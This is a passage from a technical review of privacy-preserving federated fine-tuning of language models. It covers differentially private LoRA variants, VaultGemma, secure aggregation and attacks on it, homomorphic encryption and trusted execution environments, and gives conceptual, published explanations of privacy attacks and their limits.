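The second part comes from N_B N_A and grows with the square of the hidden dimension d, so it can become a bigger problem in wide models. When Liu and colleagues simulated a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, LoRA disturbed it less than full fine-tuning did at low noise but more at high noise.

Averaging the matrices A and B separately introduces an error even without noise. Suppose one client has B = 1 and A = 1, and another has B = 3 and A = 3. The average of their products is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but a server that averages the matrices separately gets 2 × 2 = 4.

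*Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) solves both problems by freezing A at its random starting values. The noisy product is then (B + N_B)A = BA + N_B A, which contains no product of two noise terms, and the average is exact because every client has the same A. However, A also determines which features of the input the correction can use, so freezing it limits the correction to r random combinations of them.

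Later methods try to train both matrices without multiplying the noise. In *FedSVD* (2025), clients train only B, and the server then splits the combined product into a new B and A. FedASK, by Wen and colleagues, does something similar with compressed matrices. FedPower, by Tran and colleagues, multiplies each client's matrices first and adds noise while splitting the result. When the server computes the new matrices from updates that already contain noise, the split causes no further privacy loss.

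Liu and colleagues' method, LA-LoRA, trains B in one local step and A in the next. This eliminates the term N_B N_A only within a single step, though they write that it eliminates the term. After two steps, both matrices contain noise and the model multiplies them. Training A against an already noisy B may correct some of the error, which could explain why the method still works better than training both at once.

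*Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces AS-LoRA, which chooses between the LoRA matrices A and B separately for each layer and round. It bases the choice on scores that clients compute from their gradients, and Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Their argument holds if the scores depend only on noisy gradients, but clients also evaluate the loss on their private data at two nearby settings of the weights, and the resulting loss values would need noise of their own.

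### Scores with and without DP

The next table compares recent tests of federated LoRA with record-level DP. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The other scores are average accuracies on classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The averages for Liu and colleagues come from their four separate scores. A dash means no score is available for comparison.

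| Study | Model and clients | Test | Method | No DP | ε = 6 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 10 clients | MMLU | Plain LoRA | 45.1% | 43.3% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| | | | FedASK | 46.2% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 45.8% |
| Wen and colleagues | Llama-2-13B, 10 clients | GSM8K | Plain LoRA | 48.5% | 19.3% | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| | | | FedASK | 50.0% | 27.7% | 24.8% | 22.7% |
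| Tran and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, 6 clients | Classification | Plain LoRA | 88.0% | 85.9% | 83.5% | – |
| | | | FedPower | 89.5% | 86.6% | 85.2% | – |
| Kim and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, 6 clients with uneven data | Classification | Plain LoRA | – | – | 73.1% | – |
| | | | AS-LoRA | – | – | 82.8% | 77.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | RoBERTa-base, 20 clients | Classification | Plain LoRA | – | – | 86.1% | 84.5% |
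| | | | LA-LoRA | – | – | 87.9% | 87.3% |

In experiments that included a comparison without DP, classification scores fell by about four points at ε = 3. Maths scores fell far more, and even the best method solved less than half as many problems at ε = 1 as without DP. Small errors do more harm in maths because an answer requires many correct tokens in a row, whereas a classifier only chooses among a few labels. Wen and colleagues also used batches of only six examples for the maths model, which left few gradients to average the noise over. Larger batches might have reduced the drop.

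The small losses on MMLU do not establish that DP noise does little harm, because tuning may have taught the model little that MMLU measures, leaving little for the noise to degrade. All the methods scored between 45% and 46% without DP, and Wen and colleagues give no score for the untuned model. Wen and colleagues also suggest that noise can improve a model, because plain LoRA's score on a programming test rose from 11.6% to 12.8% at ε = 1. That test has 164 problems, so the rise amounts to two more correct answers and could easily be chance.

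Epsilon alone doesn't predict how much quality a model loses. Tran et al. and Kim et al. used the same model and the same number of clients, but plain LoRA scored ten points lower at ε = 3 in Kim et al.'s tests. Those tests used uneven data, half as many rounds and a slightly different set of tasks. The results also varied a lot between runs. On one task, the standard deviation was 10.6 points for plain LoRA at ε = 3 and 12.5 points for AS-LoRA at ε = 1. A hospital might not be able to make several attempts, and each would use more of its privacy budget.

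Uneven data across clients can reduce accuracy more than the privacy noise does. When Liu and colleagues trained an image model on Tiny-ImageNet, tightening the privacy budget from ε = 3 to ε = 1 lowered plain LoRA's accuracy only from 30.6% to 30.2%. At ε = 3, LA-LoRA reached 80.8% when clients held more similar pictures, but 62.0% when their pictures were very different.

### VaultGemma, trained with DP from the start

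None of these experiments applied DP to the original model's training data. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with DP from the beginning. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model trained this way. Google trained the model centrally, so its results show how much DP reduces model quality at scale without the added difficulties of federation.

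The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google used a noise multiplier of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences. By the same arithmetic as before, the noise in each step was about 0.04 times as long as the clipping limit, even with a billion weights.

Batches that large require a lot of computing. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over its dataset, on 2,048 of Google's processors. If ten hospitals shared the work equally, each would have to process nearly 52,000 sequences at each step.

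The table compares VaultGemma with a newer Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, neither of which was trained with DP. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
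| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That seems fair, though VaultGemma scores well below GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Privacy doesn't explain all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. In return for the lower quality, Google's test found no memorised text in VaultGemma, while it found some in every other Gemma model.

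### Rare facts

The largest relative loss in the table is on factual knowledge. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B centrally with LoRA on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI that were newer than the model's original training data. They then asked the model to write articles on the same subjects and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported.

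For the AI articles, this share was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With DP it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the private models had learned almost none of the new facts. They wrote false statements instead of leaving out what they had failed to learn. In the better articles, human reviewers found that the source supported 54% of the claims from the ordinary model and 32% of those from the private model at ε = 16.

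On science articles, the private model often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one but made more false claims. A team that checks only perplexity, the usual measure in this field, could therefore conclude that privacy hadn't reduced the model's quality. Facts that GPT-J had learned before fine-tuning were largely unaffected.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. With a small ε, a model can't reliably learn a fact that appears in only one record, since that would reveal whether the record was in the training data. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it, and that under stricter privacy budgets even the highest frequencies they tried weren't enough. DP therefore works better for hospitals that want a model to learn common patterns in their notes than for those that want it to learn about rare diseases.

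### What the guarantee leaves out

Some published privacy budgets are too large to guarantee much. The looser budget in the Wikipedia tests by Ramesh and colleagues, ε = 16, allows an outcome's probability to grow almost nine-million-fold. The noise may still stop real attacks. Tran and colleagues tried three membership-inference attacks at budgets up to ε = 9, and none did better than guessing. DP at ε = 8 also reduced extraction in the Enron tests by Rashid and colleagues. But as with pruning, these results show only that particular attacks failed or did less well.

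Even with a small ε, protection weakens when a secret appears in more than one record or client's data. A phone number that appears in 50 emails has 50 chances to influence the model. For VaultGemma, Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted the repeats as separate records. If each sequence is protected at ε = 2, seven copies of it have a combined limit of ε = 14. Client-level DP doesn't solve this if several clients hold the same secret, as when three hospitals have treated the same patient. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu et al., 2024) cites an earlier study in which DP made personal details harder to extract from fine-tuned models but didn't prevent extraction.

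Private fine-tuning also does not protect the people whose data was used in pre-training. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling the fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security, because anyone with the weights can still look for text memorised during pre-training.

Differential privacy doesn't keep the model itself secret. In ordinary federated training, every client still receives the full weights and architecture, and the added noise doesn't change the size of the messages that an outsider can observe.

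Finally, the proof applies only if someone adds the noise. Ge and colleagues point out that a company has a reason to leave it out, since doing so gives a better model. They cite a report that one component of Apple's system was sending data with DP switched off. Clients that add their own noise can check their own software, but clients that rely on the server to add it can't tell from the finished model whether it did.

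## Secure aggregation, encryption and trusted hardware

If the server adds the noise for differential privacy, clients have to trust it with their updates and to add the noise. Cryptography can hide the updates from the server. Trusted hardware can hide them too, and can also let outsiders check what the server did with them.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation lets a server add up the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Most later protocols build on the one Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) published in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*.

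Suppose three clients hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 10 for clients 1 and 2, 4 for clients 1 and 3, and 6 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the client listed first adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

- Client 1 sends 5 + 10 + 4 = 19
- Client 2 sends 7 − 10 + 6 = 3
- Client 3 sends 9 − 4 − 6 = −1

The server adds 19, 3 and −1 and gets 21, which equals 5 + 7 + 9. The masks cancel because each one is added once and subtracted once.

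A real update has millions of numbers, each with its own masks. The clients round these numbers to integers and use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) sets the limit at 2³². If the masks are spread evenly over that range, a masked number is equally likely to take any value, so it reveals nothing by itself. Each pair of clients agrees on a short secret seed, and both expand it into the same long string of random-looking numbers, so they don't have to send each other whole masks.

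### When clients drop out

Suppose client 3 loses its connection after agreeing on its masks but before sending anything. The server gets 19 + 3 = 22 instead of 12, because nothing cancels the masks 4 and 6.

To prepare for dropouts, each client splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every other client. Any t shares are enough to rebuild the key, but fewer reveal nothing about it. If client 3 drops out, the server asks the remaining clients for their shares of client 3's key, works out the missing masks and subtracts them.

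This repair creates a new risk if client 3 was only slow. If its −1 arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can unmask it by computing −1 + 4 + 6 = 9. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add another mask that it shares with nobody, and split the seed for that mask into shares too. The other clients give the server shares of a client's key if that client dropped out, or shares of its private seed if it didn't, but never both.

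A malicious server could still tell some clients that client 3 had dropped out and tell others that it hadn't. A stricter version of the protocol makes the clients sign and compare lists of who is still present. It also needs identities that the server can't forge, or the server could invent all the other clients.

If some clients might collude with the server, t must be more than two thirds of the total. With six hospitals, t is 5. The protocol then remains secure if one hospital passes everything it knows to the server, but it can't finish if two drop out.

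### The cost at the size of a large model

Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that masking multiplies traffic by 1.73 for 1,024 clients with about a million 16-bit numbers each, and by 1.98 for 16,384 clients with about 17 million each. LoRA updates can be similar in size. In *FedAttr* (2026), a rank-64 update to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model contains 24.1 million numbers. With ten clients, Bonawitz and colleagues' formula gives 20 bits per number instead of 16, so each upload grows from 48 MB to 60 MB.

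*Beyond Parameter Aggregation* gives a LoRA upload of 504 MiB per round for a model with about 405 billion parameters. A hospital or a bank could send that much even if masking doubled it.

Computing time is a bigger problem when there are many clients. The table gives the server's time on a single processor core for updates of 100,000 numbers.

| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
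|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

Dropouts slow the server down because it has to regenerate every mask that a missing client shared with a remaining one. If 50 of 500 clients drop out, the server has to regenerate 50 × 450 = 22,500 masks. The time grows in proportion to the length of the update, so an update of 24.1 million numbers would take the same machine about four hours.

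If one of ten hospitals dropped out, the server would need to regenerate only 18 masks, which would take about 12 seconds for the LoRA update. A full update to a model with 8 billion parameters would take about an hour, and the server could divide that work among many cores.

Research since 2017 has concentrated on federations with many clients. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding masks as a major bottleneck in these federations. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, by Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, presents a protocol in which each client's overhead rises only slowly as more clients join. *DisAgg* (2026) has a small group of clients add up the updates and needs no masks. In tests with more than 10,000 clients, it was at least three times as fast as the best earlier protocol. The paper describes the updates in those tests as having 10,000 or more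 numbers, so the result is weak evidence about updates with tens of millions.

Secure aggregation also stops the server from checking updates for sabotage. Bonawitz and colleagues note that a client that doubled its real values would be hard to catch.

### What the sum still reveals

The masks used in secure aggregation hide individual updates but not their sum. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered whole sentences from such sums, using only the models shared with every client.

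A server can also compare sums from different rounds. If clients 1, 2 and 3 produce 21 in one round, and clients 1 and 2 produce 12 in the next, client 3's number must be 9. Lam and colleagues built an attack on this idea, and Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) describe it in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. The attack requires the server to send out the same model every round and know who took part, and the clients to train on the same data each time. Pasquini and colleagues think the attack doesn't apply to large phone networks, where a phone rarely takes part twice. A few hospitals that train on all their records in every round come much closer to meeting the attack's conditions.

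### Sending clients different models

Pasquini and colleagues found a more direct way around secure aggregation. The protocol guarantees that the server learns only the sum of the clients' updates, but the server supplies the model and so influences those updates.

In their main attack, the server sends the normal model to one client and sends the others an altered model that makes all their gradients zero. In the example, clients 2 and 3 now have 0 instead of 7 and 9, so the three clients send 19, −4 and −10, which add up to client 1's private number, 5. The attack succeeds with any number of clients, even though the masking works as designed.

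LoRA offers no obvious protection. The gradient for each of its two matrices, A and B, is zero when the other matrix is zero, so a client that receives both as zeros can only return zeros. Clients can easily detect this, however. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that any client with an all-zero gradient should drop out of the round, which would leave the server with too few clients to remove the masks.

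They also designed a less noticeable attack that zeroes only a few of the other clients' gradient entries. The server trains the target's model so that these entries are non-zero only if a particular picture is in the target's batch. In a small image network, the attack used two parameters, or 0.0007% of the total. Its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 pictures and never fell below 96%. The errors were false positives, often caused by similar pictures. Clients could hardly notice two zeros, since honest updates contain many.

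Checking that all clients have the same model prevents both attacks. Clients can sign a hash of the model they received and compare it with the others' hashes, but this may add a round of messages. Alternatively, they can compute each mask from both the shared seed and the model, which needs no extra messages. If clients 1 and 2 have different models, one might add 10 while the other subtracts 3, so their masks don't cancel and the server gets a meaningless total.

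Both checks depend on identities that the server can't forge. Neither helps if the server sends the same altered model to every client. They also don't suit asynchronous systems, which combine updates computed on different versions of the model.

### Shuffling

A simpler idea is to hide who sent each update. A separate party, the shuffler, collects the updates, removes the senders' names, and sends the updates to the server in random order. The server still sees each update, so it can still run gradient inversion, and the recovered text may contain a name.

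*Fingerprint Attack* (Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko, 2023) tested whether a server could link anonymous updates from the same client. A layer's gradient is computed from the client's inputs, so a client that always writes about the same subject tends to send similar gradients. The paper's best attack pairs each gradient from one round with one from the next to minimize the total difference between paired gradients.

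The experiments used a small GPT-2-style model trained for ten rounds. With 20 clients, each holding posts from a single newsgroup, the attack correctly grouped all the updates by client. With 70 clients, each holding one person's side of a set of conversations, about half the updates in an average group came from the same person, compared with 15% for random grouping.

The newsgroup test was unusually easy because no two clients shared a topic. The server's learning rate was also only 0.000001, so the model barely changed between rounds. When Xu and colleagues raised it to 0.0001, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.53. They warn that the risk may therefore be highest late in training, when learning rates are usually lowest.

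Differential privacy reduced the linking only with enough noise. On the newsgroups data, the score fell to 0.69 at ε = 10.9 and to 0.22 at ε = 2.2, close to the random score of 0.21. With 20 clients from the conversation data, clipping the gradients without adding noise raised the score from 0.50 to 1.00 at the tightest limit tested. With noise, the score was still 0.91 at ε = 3.1 and fell to 0.30 only at ε = 1.4. Clipping may have helped the attacker by reducing the influence of a few unusual examples.

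### Adding up encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each client encrypts its update, the server adds the encrypted updates, and the clients decrypt the total. Unlike with masking, the server doesn't learn even the sum, and no recovery step is needed if a client drops out. The clients see the sum, so any of them can still try to infer other clients' data from it.

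The simplest schemes give all clients the same decryption key. *FedML-HE* (2023) proves its basic protocol secure under the assumption that the server and the clients don't collude, since one client could give the server the key to everyone's updates. Other schemes split the key so that several clients have to decrypt together. Bossy and colleagues used collective decryption in their medical experiments, where adding up three LoRA updates took 11.3 seconds and did not reduce accuracy.

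Encrypted updates can be very large. In *HE-OFT* (2026), a block of 4 MiB holds up to 16,384 numbers, or 256 bytes per number instead of the usual two. At that rate, the LoRA update of 24.1 million numbers would grow from 48 MB to about 6 GB, and a full update to an 8-billion-parameter model would grow from 16 GB to about 2 TB. Other settings produce smaller blocks, but full updates would still be impractical for most clients.

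Some systems therefore encrypt only the numbers likely to reveal the most. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) encrypt selected columns of the LoRA matrix A in *SHE-LoRA*. They compared it with MaskCrypt, which they ran with an older kind of encryption that doesn't pack many numbers together. The first two rows of the table cover five rounds of training, and the last row, from *HE-OFT*, covers one update.

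| Method | Model | Share encrypted | Encryption time | Encrypted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCrypt | OpenLLaMA-3B | 10% | 15,375 s | 5.3 GB |
| SHE-LoRA | OpenLLaMA-3B | 10% | 262 s | 1.9 GB |
| SHE-LoRA | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.125% | 242 s | 0.4 GB |

It is less clear whether partial encryption protects the data. With one column encrypted at rank 256, DAGER's ROUGE-1 on SST-2 fell from 0.90 to 0.66 for batches of four and from 0.81 to zero for batches of eight. But the unencrypted columns still contain weighted sums of the clients' token vectors. An attacker who knew about the defence could leave out the encrypted column and run the span check on the thousands that remain. SHE-LoRA also swaps columns to hide their positions, but with only one column encrypted, the attacker could try each position in turn. Liu and colleagues did not test such an attack.

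*FedML-HE* recommends encrypting the most sensitive 30% of parameters, plus the first and last layers. In its image tests, encrypting the most sensitive 10% was enough to stop the attack, while encrypting randomly chosen parameters began to work only at 42.5%. On text, encrypting the most sensitive 30% protected better than encrypting a random 75%. However, the image test used the gradient-matching attack from 2019, which pruning had also seemed to stop.

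### Google's system of September 2026

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. The machine's owner can't normally read the data inside it, and the processor can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code it is running. Daly and colleagues describe how Google now uses TEEs to train language models for its phone keyboard:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, along with fingerprints of the software that will run it.
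2. A phone checks the log, encrypts its training data and uploads it with a rule that names the permitted programs.
3. A key service, which also runs in TEEs, releases the decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation matches that rule.
4. The TEE trains the model, shares the work with other TEEs that it has checked, and adds the noise.
5. Google receives only the noisy model.

Anyone can read the program and check how it limits each person's influence and adds the noise. In the earlier system, a determined user could inspect the software on their phone but could not verify what happened on the server.

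The system also has to prevent Google from restarting the program to run the same round many times and average out most of the noise. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. A new TEE may continue from the saved state of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier round, because that would release the round-200 model again with fresh noise.

The table compares the two systems. For the figures on participation and noise, the English model trained for 5,000 rounds.

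| | Earlier system | System with TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million in about 6 days |
| Most rounds any phone joined, English model | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between one phone's contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for the same privacy budget | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Privacy budget in the live test (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
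| Training time in the live test | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The live A/B test had 3.5 million devices in each group. The new English model did about as well as the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions.

The privacy budget in the test is in zCDP, another way to measure privacy loss. A zCDP of ρ implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

Dividing the zCDP budget by three cuts ε from about 8.3 to 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. This strengthens the privacy guarantee, but 4.7 is still well above the value of 1 that NIST treats as strong protection.

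Much of the gain comes from better scheduling. In the earlier system, phones trained whenever they were charging and connected, so some took part far more often than others. With all the data already uploaded, the program can space out each phone's contributions evenly, which reduces the noise it has to add.

The design also prevents several of the attacks on updates. The operator never receives a client's gradient, so it can't invert one, and it can't single out a client by sending that client a different model. The phones also don't need the model during training, so the model's owner could use the same design to keep the weights from clients.

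So far, Google has trained only models of up to 10 million parameters this way, on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between machines.

### Is this still federated learning?

In the original definition, the data stays with its owner, but here it leaves the phone in encrypted form. Daly and colleagues rely on a definition that Google researchers proposed in 2024, which requires clients to "maintain full control over their data", over which programs may use it and over how those programs anonymise it. That definition doesn't restrict where the computation happens.

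There is a good argument for this change, since keeping data on the phone protects it poorly if the update contains most of the text, and outsiders can check far more of the new system. But a security failure would be worse, because someone who broke into a TEE could read the text directly instead of having to reconstruct it from updates. The new definition may also be of little use to a hospital whose contracts forbid it to send records elsewhere, even encrypted.

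### Checking the noise without a protected GPU

Large models need graphics processors, but many of these, including Nvidia's V100, A100 and RTX 4090, have no TEE, according to Ge and colleagues. The H100 and H200 have one, but they pass data through encrypted buffers, which adds substantial overhead in training. Only recent platforms such as the B200 fully support TEEs on both central and graphics processors. Training entirely in a central processor's TEE removes the need for a protected graphics processor, but it took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long in their language-model tests.

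Ge and colleagues instead let ordinary graphics processors compute the gradients, while a TEE on the central processor adds the noise and recomputes randomly chosen steps to check them. If the TEE checked 5% of the steps, a company that cheated in 50 steps would escape detection about 8% of the time. This increased training time by 4.4% to 14.9%.

The two processors round numbers differently, so the TEE has to tolerate small mismatches, and a dishonest company could hide small changes within that tolerance. The system limits this by keeping a running total of the mismatches it finds. The method only proves that the company added the noise. The company still holds the training data and can read it, so the method doesn't replace secure aggregation or Google's design.

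### Hiding the owner's weights

A TEE can also protect a model from the clients who train it. The owner sends the encrypted weights to a TEE on the client's machine, which trains them on the client's data without letting the client read them. Daly and colleagues cite OpenFL, an Intel system designed to work this way. OpenFL's server can also check which code ran in each client's TEE before accepting an update, which makes sabotage harder. In principle, clients could then train against the real model instead of an emulator while keeping their data on their premises.

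Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2025), in *ObfuscaTune*, deal with a related case in which the owner and the client both use a cloud company that neither trusts. Their method keeps about 5% of the model in a TEE and disguises the rest. If X is the data entering a layer and W is the layer's weight matrix, the TEE picks a random matrix R and sends out XR and R⁻¹W. The cloud's ordinary processors multiply them:

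(XR)(R⁻¹W) = XW

If X, W and R are the single numbers 3, 4 and 2, the cloud receives 6 (3 × 2) and 2 (4 ÷ 2). It multiplies them to get the correct answer, 12, without seeing the 3 or the 4. Long and colleagues use the same algebra to make old shards useless.

On four question-answering tests, the protected GPT2-XL scored within one percentage point of the unprotected model. On WebQuestions, the protected model scored 32.6%, while offsite tuning scored 19.9%. The experiment used a second graphics processor in place of the TEE, so it doesn't show how much a real TEE would slow training.

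The security argument is also incomplete. Frikha and colleagues plan to change R regularly so that the cloud can't identify words by how often their disguised vectors occur. But the cloud sees the product XW undisguised, and XW doesn't depend on R. In the first layer, the same word in the same position would produce the same result each time, at least while the weights stay the same. The researchers did not test any attacks on the data.

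### Weaknesses of the hardware

TEEs protect the contents of memory better than they hide how a program uses it. A host that can see which parts of memory a program reads, or how long each step takes, may be able to infer some of the data. Language models are vulnerable because they look up one row of the embedding table for each token, so the pattern of reads could reveal the words even if every row is encrypted. A program can prevent this by reading the whole table for each token, but this is slower.

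Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known limitations and that side channels could expose some private processing. The operator of their system can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, so their privacy guarantee can't include the extra protection from choosing phones secretly at random. They propose either shuffling the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify or having the program request more uploads than it uses.

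Physical access is a more serious problem. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, places an inexpensive device between a server's processor and its memory. It recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including keys that sign Intel's attestations. With such a signing key, an attacker can make unprotected software appear to be running in a genuine TEE. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks.

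That reply is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and trusts the data centre's staff. It is less reassuring when the TEE must protect data from the data centre's owner, or protect a model from a client that keeps the machine in its own server room. Google's system limits the damage somewhat by making decryption keys expire, for example after 30 days. Uploads that an attacker copied should then become unreadable, provided the key service has deleted the keys and nobody extracted them first.
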